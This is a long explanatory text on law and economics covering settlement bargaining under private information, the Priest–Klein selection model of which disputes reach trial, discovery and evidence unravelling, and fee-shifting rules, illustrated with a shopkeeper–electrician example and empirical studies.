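Sieg (2000), in *Estimating a Bargaining Model with Asymmetric Information*, estimated such a model for medical malpractice disputes in Florida. In the model, one side makes a demand, the other accepts or rejects it, and a jury decides the rejected cases. It reproduced most of the qualitative and quantitative features of the data. Sieg then used it to simulate the effects of limiting lawyers' contingency fees and capping jury awards.

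Silveira (2017), in *Bargaining with Asymmetric Information*, applied Bebchuk's model to plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence or reduced charges. The data covered violent crime cases in North Carolina's superior courts, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Bargaining with asymmetric information*. The parties bargain over a sentence instead of a payment, and a defendant who thinks an acquittal is likely has more reason to refuse a deal.

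Silveira estimated that lower mandatory minimum sentences could greatly reduce the total time courts order people to serve, but might increase the number of convictions. Silveira also estimated that if plea bargains were banned, more than 20% of the defendants who now receive prison or jail sentences would be acquitted, depending on the type of case.

The shopkeeper's case shows how that can happen. The electricians who pay her 50 have values of p between 0.4 and 0.6, so about half of them would have owed nothing after a trial. They pay because they don't know which half they'd be in. The 20% also doesn't mean that those defendants are innocent, since a court can acquit a guilty person for lack of evidence.

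Both studies show that private information can account for the patterns in real disputes, but a good fit doesn't prove that private information caused them. For malpractice disputes, economists have also fitted models in which the two sides start with different priors. The results of simulating a ban on plea bargains depend more heavily on the model than the fit does, because the data include no cases under a ban.

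More direct evidence comes from a 1991 study by Henry Farber and Michelle White, which Daughety describes. Using data from a hospital, they found that an apparent difference in what the two sides knew affected how often and how quickly cases settled.

### Can she really make only one offer?

When the electrician refuses to pay 50, the shopkeeper learns that p is between 0.2 and 0.4. By the formula, her best new demand is 30, which any electrician in that range would pay. But if he expects her to lower her demand to 30, he won't pay 50 even if his case is weak. She gets her average of 35 only if he believes she won't make a second demand.

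Daughety and Reinganum defend the single offer by pointing to the trial date. Defendants often gain from delay, so courts set deadlines, and someone has to make the last offer before the deadline. In Kathryn Spier's 1992 model, an uninformed plaintiff makes repeated demands, and some cases settle at once, many of the rest settle just before trial, and fewer settle in between. Daughety reports that a later test on American federal lawsuits from 1979 to 1981 was consistent with that pattern. Another model, in which the two sides take turns making offers, produces the same settlement as a single screening offer. These results support the simple models somewhat, but they don't show who will make the last offer in a real dispute.

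The models also assume that the plaintiff will carry out her threat to go to trial, but bargaining can make that threat less believable. Suppose p ranges from 0 to 0.4, J = 100, and a trial costs her 15 and the electrician 5. Her threat is believable at first because a trial is worth 20 − 15 = 5 to her on average. Bebchuk's condition puts the cutoff at 0.2 and her demand at 25. But the electricians who refuse have an average p of only 0.1, so she would lose an average of 5 by trying those cases and would rather drop them. If an electrician with a higher p knows that, he won't pay 25 either.

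Barry Nalebuff showed in 1987 that a plaintiff in this position demands more. If she asks for 35, electricians with p up to 0.3 refuse. Their average p is 0.15, which is just enough to make a trial worth its cost to her, so her threat is believable again. But 75% of cases now go to trial instead of 50%.

Private information can also help plaintiffs who would never go to trial. In an example from Daughety, a company faces plaintiffs whose real losses are nothing (10% of them), $10,000 (30%) or $50,000 (60%), and a trial costs each side $2,000. The company can't tell them apart, so it does best by offering everyone $8,000. The plaintiffs with the largest losses refuse and go to trial. Everyone else accepts, including the 10% who lost nothing, and paying that 10% raises the company's average cost per case from $33,600 to $34,400.

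## Which disputes reach trial: the Priest–Klein model

In the main screening example, plaintiffs would have won 40% of cases if every case had gone to trial, but they won only 30% of the actual trials. Anyone who looked only at the verdicts would have underestimated the strength of the shopkeepers' claims. Priest and Klein (1984) built a model of this selection effect in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*.

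Lawyers mainly remember the article for predicting that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials whatever the legal standard. Klerman and Lee think its lasting contribution is the simpler point that cases that reach trial differ from those that settle.

### From facts to odds

Most models of settlement start with p, the plaintiff's chance of winning, but Priest and Klein start with the facts. In disputes over bad wiring, for example, each case has a position y on a line that runs from the most careful electricians on the left to the most careless on the right. The law sets a threshold, y*, and an electrician has to pay if y is at least y*. In the model, courts decide every case correctly, so all the uncertainty comes from the two sides' imperfect view of the facts.

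The shopkeeper and the electrician each read the facts as y plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Neither side is biased on average, but either may be too optimistic in a particular case.

Each side then turns its reading into a probability. The shopkeeper knows that her reading, y₁, could be wrong, so she works out how likely it is that the real position is past the threshold:

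p₁ = Φ((y₁ − y*)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The electrician does the same with his reading to get p₂. They go to trial if

p₁ − p₂ > (C − S)/J

which is the condition from the optimism model, with the cost of settling, S, subtracted from the cost of a trial.

The same disagreement about the facts matters much more when the case is close to the threshold. In Klerman and Lee's illustration, the defendant's reading is one standard deviation below the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's reading is on the threshold, she puts her chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If her reading is two standard deviations below the threshold, she puts her chance at 2.2% and he puts it at 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. With J = 100, C = 20 and no settlement costs, a case goes to trial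 if the gap is more than 20 points, so the first pair goes to trial and the second settles.

Klerman and Lee suggest a reason for having the parties estimate the facts first, rather than estimating the plaintiff's chance of winning, p, directly. If each side misjudged p by some typical amount, a plaintiff with a real chance of 0.02 would sometimes estimate it below zero. The scale for the facts has no upper or lower limit, so errors can be equally large everywhere on it.

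With the same costs, the chance of a trial depends on the case's real position as follows.

| Distance from the threshold | Chance of trial |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 1 standard deviation (σ) | 24% |
| 2 standard deviations | 9% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1% |

Even cases exactly on the threshold settle about two-thirds of the time. In half of them, the shopkeeper rates her chances of winning lower than the electrician does, and in some of the others, she rates them higher but not by enough to cause a trial.

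### Why plaintiffs might win half

The chance of a trial is the same at equal distances on either side of the threshold, so if cases were spread evenly along the line, plaintiffs would win half of all trials. Real disputes needn't be spread evenly. The next table uses a bell curve of disputes in which plaintiffs would win 20% if every case were tried, and shows what happens as both sides read the facts more accurately. Their errors are given as multiples of the standard deviation of the cases' real positions. As in Priest and Klein's original model, neither side takes the distribution of cases into account.

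| Size of errors (σ) | Share of cases tried | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 46% |

When the parties' errors are small, only cases very close to the threshold remain in doubt. About half of those cases fall on each side of it, even though most disputes fall on the defendant's side. The win rate at trial therefore approaches 50% as the errors approach zero, but never reaches it, because parties who made no errors would agree about every case and settle.

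Priest and Klein supported their claims with simulations and graphs. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman 2016) supplied the first full proofs more than thirty years later. Klerman and Lee's essay distinguishes five claims, some of which have held up much better than others.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Status in the Priest–Klein model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried cases are not a random sample of disputes | Proved |
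| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides predict more accurately, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | Proved for equal stakes |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every case were tried | Conditional |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved in the limit |
| No inferences | Nobody can learn about the law, the judges or the quality of cases from the win rate | False in general |

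The proofs of the limit results assume little about the distribution of disputes, only that some disputes lie at the threshold and that their number doesn't jump there. The fifty-percent bias hypothesis needs stronger assumptions. With equal stakes, it holds if the errors are small enough. With larger errors, it holds for a bell curve, as in the table, but can fail for other distributions.

Unequal stakes change the result because they make one side more eager to settle. Suppose losing would cost the electrician 200, including business lost when customers hear about it, while the shopkeeper would still win 100. If she puts her chance of winning at 0.5 and he puts it at 0.1, she wants at least 40 and he will pay at most 30, so they go to trial. If she puts it at 0.9 and he puts it at 0.5, she wants at least 80 and he will pay up to 110, so they settle. Their estimates differ by 0.4 in both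 cases, but he goes to trial only in the one he expects to win. A patent holder who sues may instead be the side with more at stake, since a ruling that the patent is invalid could prevent her from suing anyone else who copies the invention.

The no-inferences hypothesis followed from Priest and Klein's belief that selection was very strong. Suppose the law in the last example changes so that plaintiffs would win half of all disputes instead of 20%. By symmetry, they will also win half of all trials. If the errors are small, the hypothesis is roughly right, because the win rate at trial rises only from 46% to 50% and researchers could easily miss the change. If the errors are large, the hypothesis is badly wrong, because the win rate doubles from 25% to 50%.

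### When one side knows more

In the private-information models, whether a case reaches trial depends on the strength of the informed side's position rather than on how close the case is. According to Klerman and Lee, Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that the better-informed side generally wins more often, and Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that any win rate at trial is possible.

Suppose half of all electricians have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.6, with J = 100 and trial costs of 10 each. The shopkeeper can't tell them apart. She does better by demanding 100 than by settling every case for 70. Those with p = 0.9 pay, the others refuse, and plaintiffs win 60% of trials. If the two values are instead 0.5 and 0.2, her best demand is 60, and plaintiffs win 20% of trials. The win rate is the p of the defendants who refuse, so it can take almost any value.

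In the first example, the defendants know more but still lose most trials. Their advantage is visible only when the tried cases are compared with those that settled. They win 40% of trials, but would have won only 25% if every case had been tried.

Priest and Klein's prediction assumes that two sides settle whenever a suitable payment exists. Gelbach (2016) writes that this rule fell out of favor because it is hard to derive from people acting in their own best interest. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also suggests that private information will often prevent such settlements. But the theorem assumes that the two sides' private values are unrelated, whereas the shopkeeper and the electrician are reading the same facts, so if her reading is high, his probably is too. Lee and Klerman cite a 1992 proof by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny that related values make efficient bargaining possible,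 though it may need a third party who covers any shortfall and breaks even on average.

Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, dropped the assumption. They gave each side a private but related reading of the case and specified how they bargain, either through a single take-it-or-leave-it offer or simultaneous proposals as in Friedman and Wittman's model. Close cases were still more likely to go to trial than extreme ones, and under some reasonable assumptions the win rate approached 50% as the readings became more accurate.

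The disagreement is therefore mostly about what each party to a dispute knows. Close cases tend to reach trial if both parties are uncertain about the same facts, while the informed party's stronger cases tend to reach trial if only one party knows the facts well.

### How close are courts to the limit?

A result about litigants who predict very accurately is useful only if real litigants do. Priest and Klein thought they did, because they assumed that the 99% of American cases that never reached trial had settled. If only one case in a hundred fails to settle, the two sides must nearly always agree about the outcome.

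If about two-thirds of cases settle, litigants must disagree far more often. In the table above, plaintiffs win 46% of trials when 3% of cases are tried, but only 25% when 22% are tried, which is close to the 20% they would win with no selection. We should not expect the limit result to hold in countries where only a fifth of cases settle.

Priest and Klein also miscalculated the cost term, (C − S)/J. They set it at one-third because American plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a contingent fee, usually a third of the client's recovery. But a client who pays a third whether she settles or goes to trial saves nothing on her lawyer by settling, so her part of C − S is zero. Their figure also omits the defendant's costs, which belong in the formula. Klerman and Lee say these mistakes contributed to Priest and Klein's belief that prediction errors were very small.

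### Verdicts in cases that settled

A settled case has no verdict, so researchers can't test for selection simply by comparing tried cases with settled ones. They have found a few other ways to test for it.

Klerman and Lee consider a 2007 study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello perhaps the best test. Experts reviewed insurers' files on medical malpractice claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. If the two kinds of claim were equally common, those involving errors would make up only about 30% of trials. Doctors, or their insurers, seem to settle the claims they deserve to lose. This may be because they know more than the patient about what happened, or because a public defeat would damage the doctor's reputation, so the study doesn't show whether private information or unequal stakes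 explains the pattern.

Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation*, found real verdicts in settled cases from medieval England. Victims of crime usually prosecuted the offender themselves, and the two often settled before the royal judges arrived. From 1239, judges sent many of these defendants to trial despite the settlement. They could do this without the victim's help because jurors were local men who already knew about the dispute or had asked around.

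In a 1247 case, Ivo Quarel had struck a man named John on the head with a hatchet, dragged him through a window and falsely accused him of theft. John settled and told the court he no longer wanted to prosecute. The jurors still reported what Ivo had done, and Ivo promised to pay the king 40 marks, which Klerman estimates was worth about $40,000 in 2011 money.

Klerman's figures for 1239 to 1263 are as follows. Dropped cases are those in which the victim gave up without a settlement.

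| Outcome | Cases | Guilty as charged | Partly guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 60 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Tried without a settlement | 123 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| Dropped | 57 | 21% | 5% | 74% |

Klerman and Lee's essay accidentally swaps the two main figures, giving 82% for the litigated cases and 37% for the settled ones. Klerman's original tables clearly show the opposite, and the essay later describes the prosecutors' win rate at trial as low.

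The difference is large, but 68 of the 128 cases known to have settled have no recorded verdict. If the defendants in all 68 were innocent, only 38% of settling defendants were guilty as charged, about the same as in the tried cases. Klerman thinks this unlikely, because clerks regularly recorded innocent verdicts in dropped cases. Jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt, but that would have been reasonable only if guilty defendants did settle more often, which is the selection effect in question.

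As with malpractice, more than one theory fits. A convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the king, while the victim got no money, so the defendant had more at stake. The defendant had also often seen the crime when the victim's family hadn't. It is harder to explain with the Priest–Klein model why about two-thirds of the cases that were settled or tried went to trial. One possible reason is that people rarely hired lawyers and a settlement could itself bring a fine. If settling costs more than a trial, C − S is negative and the model predicts many trials.

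The main evidence against selection comes from New York City, where lawyers who work for contingent fees must file statements showing how much each client received, even if the case settled. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) found that 84% of these cases settled between 2004 and 2013, and that settled and litigated cases had nearly identical average recoveries.

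Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, compared the whole distribution of trial awards with that of settlements. They multiplied each award by the overall chance of winning, to allow for plaintiffs who got nothing at trial, and the adjusted awards closely resembled the settlements. Every existing model predicted some selection, so they built a new model that predicts none.

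Equal averages alone don't rule out selection. If plaintiffs had a 50% chance in every tried case, while half the settled cases were nearly certain wins and half nearly certain losses, the averages would still match. The distributions would normally differ, though, which makes the second study stronger evidence than the first. But the severity of injuries varies so much that it could hide a difference in the odds. Leandra Lederman's study of tax disputes, which Klerman and Lee also describe, did find a difference, with higher-stakes cases more likely to go to trial.

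### What win rates can reveal

Most researchers have data only on verdicts, and many have checked whether plaintiffs win half of trials. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all of them found a different rate. One study they list, by Yun-chien Chang and William Hubbard, used data from Taiwan, where few cases settle. A win rate other than 50% there doesn't contradict the limit hypothesis, because Taiwanese litigants are far from the limit.

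Joel Waldfogel's 1995 study was a better test because it compared win rates across groups of cases with different trial rates. Plaintiffs won close to half the time where only about 10% of cases went to trial, but win rates were often far from 50% where trials were common. The table of shrinking errors has the same pattern.

In *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, Waldfogel (1998) used this relationship to compare the two explanations of trial. If informed parties go to trial only when they expect to win, the win rate should move toward 0% or 100% as trials become rarer, not toward 50%. The data fitted divergent expectations better. But in cases that judges decided before trial, one side won most of the time, which suggested that private information mattered early in litigation. Waldfogel argues that early rulings and settlements remove both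 the likely winners and the likely losers, leaving close cases for trial.

This comparison assumes that the informed side can more or less foresee the verdict, but in Bebchuk's model that side may know only the odds. If p ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and rising costs make trials rarer, the win rate falls toward 20%, not zero. Private information can therefore produce many patterns besides the one Waldfogel tested, although they would center on 50% only by some coincidence.

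The evidence on unequal stakes is weaker. In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller compared types of case and found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower when defendants had more at stake, a result of borderline statistical significance. They had to judge the stakes from the type of case, because court records rarely show how a defeat would affect someone's reputation.

Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test of the no-inferences hypothesis. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession have trouble finding new ones, so more of them will bring weak discrimination claims. If nobody could infer the quality of cases from win rates, plaintiffs should win as often in recessions as at other times, but they won less often. Studies showing that a judge's race or the president who appointed the judge affects outcomes are also evidence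 against the hypothesis, since a strong enough selection effect would hide those differences.

Researchers can learn something from trials, as long as they don't treat them as typical disputes. In Klerman's data, 37% of the defendants who went to trial without settling were guilty as charged, but the figure is 52% when those who settled are included. Theft cases show how easily a test based only on trials can mislead. Juries convicted 56% of the defendants in litigated theft cases and 75% of those who had settled, so the selection ran in the predicted direction. The 56% alone would seem to contradict the prediction that the side with more at stake wins most trials.

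The same problem affects any record of disputes that the parties fought out, including wars. A list of past wars leaves out the disputes that states settled peacefully. If states mostly fight when they are evenly matched, the list will make the outcome of a typical dispute look less certain than it is. If they fight when one of them privately knows that it is strong, the list will overstate how often a state in its position would win. Nobody can tell which bias the list has, or how much to correct for it, without evidence about the disputes that ended in a deal.

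## Discovery: making each side show its evidence

In the private-information models, cases go to trial because one side knows something the other doesn't. Sometimes that side can prove what it knows. If the electrician has invoices proving that another contractor rewired the stockroom, he will probably send copies to the shopkeeper's lawyer, because the shopkeeper will then settle for less. So courts need discovery only for what people won't show voluntarily, which in theory could be nothing.

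### How silence can give everything away

Suppose the electrician kept a log of his wiring tests, and anyone who reads it will know whether the shopkeeper's chance of winning, p, is 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. She knows the log exists and thinks the three values are equally likely. She could win 100, and a trial would cost each of them 10. For simplicity, suppose they settle for the award she expects after seeing the log or not being shown it.

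If no electrician ever showed his log, she would expect 40. An electrician with p = 0.3 can do better by showing his log and paying 30. She knows this, so if he stays silent she rules out 0.3 and expects 45, the average for the other two. Then an electrician with p = 0.4 does better by showing his log and paying 40. Only the one with p = 0.5 has no reason to show it, so she can infer from his silence what the log contains, and he pays 50.

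Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery* (Cooter and Rubinfeld, 1994) illustrates it with car manufacturers. If one advertises fifty miles to the gallon and a competitor doesn't mention mileage, buyers should assume that the competitor's car gets less. Where the argument holds, a court doesn't need to compel disclosure.

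### Why people hold evidence back

Proving something often costs money. Suppose an engineer must check the log, for a fee of 6, before it counts as evidence. An electrician with p = 0.3 still pays for the check, since 30 + 6 is less than the 40 a trial would cost him. One with p = 0.4 doesn't, because 40 + 6 is more than the 45 he pays if he keeps quiet, so the unravelling stops after one step.

Disclosure may not start at all if the shopkeeper can make a single final demand. When she sees a log with p = 0.3, she demands 40, exactly what a trial would cost him. He gains nothing by showing her the log, and he loses the engineer's fee. Sobel (1989), in *An Analysis of Discovery Rules*, finds the same in a model where both sides have secrets. Defendants with strong cases never gain by disclosing, and those with weak cases prefer to hide their evidence, so nobody discloses voluntarily if disclosure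 costs anything.

Some facts cannot be proved before a trial. In Shavell's *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (1989), plaintiffs privately know how much a court would award them. Those who expect more than a certain amount reveal their expected award if they can prove it, and settle for more than they would have by staying silent. Those who expect less stay silent and also settle. In this model, no case would go to trial if every plaintiff could prove what they knew beforehand.

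Evidence can prevent many trials even when only some people have it. In the example of the shopkeeper who lost stock worth either 60 or 100, half the cases went to trial when the two losses were equally common and the electrician made the offer. Now suppose four-fifths of the shopkeepers with large losses still have their receipts. The electrician settles with them for about 90 and offers everyone else 50. Only shopkeepers with large losses whose receipts burned in the fire refuse, since they can prove their losses with witnesses at trial, so 10% of all cases go to trial.

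Silence is also harder to interpret when the other side may have no evidence to show. Suppose half of all electricians kept no log and know no more about the wiring than she does. An electrician with the worst log can stay silent and pass as one of them. For every electrician hiding a bad log, three have none, so she expects an average of 42.5 from a silent one, and the electrician with the worst log pays that instead of 50.

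A party with plenty of evidence can show only the most favorable part. If the electrician has fifty photographs of his work, he can show her the five best, all of them genuine. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions.

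A party that expects a trial may prefer to save its evidence to surprise the other side in court. Cooter and Rubinfeld assume that evidence is usually worth more in settlement talks, but they cite Shavell's point that surprise can be worth more than early disclosure.

Finally, unravelling requires the other side to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this in a laboratory game in which sellers could truthfully report a product's quality or say nothing. Buyers weren't suspicious enough when sellers said nothing, so sellers with poor products could benefit from silence. Lawyers should be more suspicious than shoppers, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

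### Does compulsion prevent trials?

Forcing people to share evidence can cause trials as well as prevent them. Cooter and Rubinfeld start from the optimism model. Each side already has a reason to correct the other's false optimism, because an opponent who expects less from a trial will accept a worse deal, but neither wants to correct the other's false pessimism. Compulsory discovery therefore tends to uncover evidence that makes the side asking for it more confident, and so less willing to settle.

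Suppose the electrician has an email in which he admits skipping a test, but he thinks his expert will convince the jury that the test didn't matter. The shopkeeper hasn't seen the email. Without discovery, both put her chance of winning at 0.5, and they settle for 50. If she gets the email in discovery, her estimate may rise to 0.75 while his stays at 0.5. She now wants at least 65 and he will pay at most 60, so they go to trial.

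Two sides who have seen the same evidence should predict more similar awards, so fewer pairs will be too optimistic to settle. If each side's expected award varies independently around 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and a trial costs 20 in total, 24% of cases go to trial. If sharing evidence cuts the standard deviation to 10, 8% do.

Besides fewer trials, Cooter and Rubinfeld list fairer settlements, more accurate trials, lower costs and the removal of meritless cases among the purposes of discovery. Without the email, the shopkeeper accepts 50 for a claim that may be worth much more. A rule that gets the email disclosed may make settlements fairer and trials more accurate while also making a trial more likely.

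Compulsory disclosure looks better in the private-information models. In Sobel's model, the defendant makes an offer. If the plaintiff refuses it, the defendant must reveal how strong his case is, at some cost to himself. The plaintiff then makes a final demand. Compared with a rule under which the defendant reveals nothing, this rule reduces trials, helps plaintiffs and hurts defendants.

The main screening example supports the same conclusion. If the shopkeeper could see p, every case would settle and her average would rise from 35 to 50, partly at the expense of electricians with weak cases. But her gain depends on her making the final demand. Sobel warns that most of the model's results depend on such details, including the number of bargaining rounds and who makes the last offer.

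Real discovery narrows the shopkeeper's uncertainty without removing it. In that example, the possible values of p had a spread w of 0.4 and half the cases went to trial, so the two sides spent an average of 10 per dispute on trials. If discovery reduces w to 0.25, the trial-rate formula gives 20%, and average spending on trials falls to 4. Discovery then saves money only if it costs the two sides together less than 6 per dispute.

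Discovery also includes some of the preparation for trial. If the two sides have already spent 5 of the trial's total cost of 20 on discovery, settling saves only the remaining 15, and the trial rate is 40% instead of 20%. The best time to settle may therefore be before discovery starts, when both sides can still save the whole cost of discovery, although they also know least about the case then.

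### Requests as pressure

The side that asks for documents usually doesn't pay for finding them. Suppose the shopkeeper can spend 1 on writing a request that would cost the electrician 15 to answer, and both know the answer will be useless as evidence. Without the request, and with p = 0.6, they would settle for 60, the middle of a range from 50 to 70. If she will make the request unless they settle, she will accept anything above 49 and he will pay anything up to 85. The middle of the range is now 67, so she gains 7 by threatening to make a pointless request.

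Cooter and Rubinfeld call a request misuse if answering it costs more than it is expected to add to the value of the requesting side's claim, and abuse if the requesting side knows this. They point out that making the requesting side pay the reasonable cost of an answer would stop both, and a judge would not have to decide how useful the evidence is.

But then the settlement could be wrong in the other direction. If the shopkeeper needs the electrician's records to prove her case and has to pay 15 for them herself, the settlement range runs from 35 to 70, and its middle is 52.5. She loses 7.5 because the evidence is in his office. Cooter and Rubinfeld therefore propose that the responding side pay up to a fixed amount and the requesting side pay for anything beyond it. This keeps basic requests affordable and discourages excessive ones, but someone has to set the amount, and one that suits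 a dispute over a stockroom may be far too low for a dispute between two large companies.

### The tools

American federal courts use several tools, each of which addresses a different reason for holding evidence back.

| Tool | What it does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disclosure | Makes each side name the witnesses and documents it may use, without waiting for a request | Surprises at trial |
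| Document requests | Make the other side hand over relevant documents, including harmful ones | Silence and selective evidence |
| Interrogatories and depositions | Make people answer questions under oath, in writing or in person | Facts that nobody wrote down, and doubt about what evidence exists |
| Sanctions | Punish people who hide or destroy evidence | False claims to have nothing |
| Protective orders | Limit who can see evidence, or excuse a party from a burdensome request | The cost of disclosure |
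| Privilege | Keeps certain communications secret, such as those between lawyer and client | None, since it protects secrecy on purpose |

Sanctions support all the other tools. If the electrician deliberately destroys emails to keep them from the shopkeeper, the judge can tell the jury to assume that those emails would have hurt his case, or even rule against him without a trial. That assumption does what unravelling was supposed to do, because he can no longer destroy his records and pass for an electrician who never kept any.

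An oath makes lying riskier, though it doesn't make a memory verifiable. In a deposition, the shopkeeper's lawyer can ask the electrician whether he tested the circuit, who else was there and whether he kept a log, and then ask his assistant the same questions. If their answers conflict, she learns something that neither would have volunteered.

Privilege keeps some information private, so some disputes probably go to trial that would otherwise settle. The usual justification for privilege is that clients wouldn't speak honestly to their lawyers if the other side could demand a record of the conversation.

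Protective orders matter most when evidence is valuable outside the case. A manufacturer might rather lose a lawsuit than let a competitor see its designs. But secrecy has drawbacks for everyone else. Daughety and Reinganum (1999) summarize the arguments for openness: other injured people may realize they have a claim, the public may avoid further harm, and later plaintiffs can reuse the evidence instead of paying to find it again. Supporters of secrecy answer that sharing evidence encourages nuisance suits and exposes trade secrets and private details.

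Standard initial disclosure covers only the evidence a party may use to support its own case. Some courts have tried making each side also disclose evidence that hurts its case at the start. In Judicature's *Point Counterpoint Rethinking Mandatory Disclosure*, Michael Lynn, a Dallas litigator, objects that this conflicts with the adversarial system, because a defense lawyer would have to imagine the worst allegations the plaintiff might make rather than respond to the case as it develops. His objection is mostly about timing, since a lawyer already has to hand over harmful documents when the other side asks. But early disclosure helps a plaintiff who wouldn't have known what to ask for.

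### What happens in practice

Paul Pecorino and Mark Van Boening tested voluntary disclosure in two laboratory bargaining games. In both, the plaintiff knew whether her case was strong or weak and could pay to prove it.

In *Costly voluntary disclosure in a screening game* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2015), the uninformed defendant made the offer. Theory predicts that he will offer a plaintiff with a proven strong case no more than she would get at trial, so she should never pay to prove it. In the experiment, plaintiffs with strong cases paid to prove them 42% of the time. They roughly broke even, apparently because defendants, out of fairness, shared some of the savings from settling.

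In *Costly Voluntary Disclosure in a Signaling Game* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2019), the plaintiff made the demand. Proof should be worth paying for when the plaintiff's case is strong, as it would have been for the shopkeeper with a large loss in the earlier signalling example. Theory predicted that every plaintiff with a strong case would disclose and no plaintiff with a weak case would. In the experiment, 67% of plaintiffs with strong cases disclosed, as did 25% of those with weak cases.

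Among plaintiffs with strong cases, the dispute rate was 50 percentage points lower for those who disclosed than for those who stayed silent. Some of that difference may reflect who chose to disclose, but it is large and in the direction the theory predicts. Fairness seems to have weakened the incentive to disclose in this game, because plaintiffs who proved their case couldn't keep all the savings. So the same habit of sharing probably made people disclose more than predicted in one game and less in the other.

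The best-known figures on the cost of real discovery come from a 2009 survey by Emery Lee and Thomas Willging for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, which asked lawyers about recently closed federal civil cases. The median cost of discovery was 1.6% of the stakes according to plaintiffs' lawyers and 3.3% according to defendants' lawyers. These are the lawyers' own estimates, and a median is little guide to the most expensive cases, but discovery in an ordinary federal case seems fairly cheap relative to the sum in dispute.

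It is harder to tell whether more disclosure leads to more settlements. In one pilot project, judges had both sides in certain employment cases exchange a standard set of information early, without waiting for requests. *Judicature* described the early experience as favorable. But in *Pilot Project for Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Diverse Action*, Lee and Cantone caution against crediting the new rules with any difference in outcomes. The cases were not randomly assigned, and judges who volunteer to try a new procedure may run their courtrooms differently in other ways.

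The researchers also couldn't tell how often the parties had exchanged the information. In some cases, the parties fairly clearly put off the exchange while they tried to settle. If those cases settled before the exchange, disclosure can't have caused the settlement, though the prospect of paying for it or revealing something harmful might have.

### Showing strength without a court

States also have private information about their strength, and they reveal some of it by fighting. A state can exaggerate the quality of its army in negotiations, but each battle gives both sides evidence that is hard to fake, so their expectations may move close enough for a peace deal. Battles also kill people and often destroy part of what the states are fighting over, whereas discovery can be expensive and slow but doesn't damage the thing in dispute.

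Discovery works because a judge can punish the electrician for hiding his log. No judge has that power over two hostile states, so either can refuse an inspection, or show its best troops and hide the rest.

States can't rely on unravelling either, because strong states also have reasons to keep secrets. Fearon points out that a state may hide its capabilities because revealing them would help its enemy prepare. A state that plans to win with a surprise attack can't prove this to the defender without ruining the plan. So when a state refuses to show its forces, its opponent can't safely conclude that it is weak.

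## Who pays the costs: fee-shifting and offer-of-settlement rules

A court can change what a trial costs each side by deciding who pays the lawyers. So far, the shopkeeper and the electrician have each paid their own lawyers, whoever won. This is the American rule. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. Most Western countries follow some version of the English rule (Katz 1998, *Indemnity of Legal Fees*), though judges often award less than the winner spent.

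American reformers have often proposed adopting the English rule. The basic models predict that it would discourage settlement, though Katz writes that practicing lawyers tend to expect it to encourage settlement.

### Two optimists under each rule

Under the English rule, the shopkeeper pays nothing if she wins and both sides' costs if she loses. A trial is therefore worth p₁J − (1 − p₁)C to her, and it costs the electrician p₂(J + C) on average. No payment suits both when

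p₁ − p₂ > C/(J + C)

Under the American rule, each side pays its own legal costs, and a dispute goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than C/J, where C is the two sides' combined trial costs and J is the judgment. If the loser pays both sides' costs, the threshold is C/(J + C). With J = 100 and C = 20, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.167, so more disputes go to trial.

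Suppose the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 0.68 and the defendant puts it at 0.5. Under the American rule, she wants at least 58 and he will pay up to 60, so they can settle. Under the English rule, she wants at least 61.6 because she expects him to pay her lawyer, which makes a trial look cheaper to her. He will still pay only 60, so they go to trial. If both were certain of winning under the English rule, neither would expect to pay any legal costs, and they would go to trial however much it cost.

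The result can reverse if they disagree about the size of the award instead. Suppose she thinks she has a 0.5 chance of winning 210, while he thinks she has a 0.8 chance of winning 100. Under the American rule, she wants at least 95 and he will pay at most 90, so they cannot settle. Under the English rule, she still wants at least 95, but he will pay up to 96 because he thinks he will probably lose and owe her costs too.

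Optimists might also choose the English rule. The pair with estimates of 0.68 and 0.5 could settle for 59 under the American rule. But suppose the plaintiff pays the defendant 1.5 to agree that the loser will pay all the costs. She now expects 60.1 from a trial and he expects to lose 58.5, so both expect to do better at trial than by settling. If people could make such agreements freely, the same cases would go to trial under either rule. *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) attributes a general version of this argument to John Donohue. According to Katz, the fee agreements Donohue found came mostly from standard forms, such as leases that make tenants pay their landlord's lawyers.

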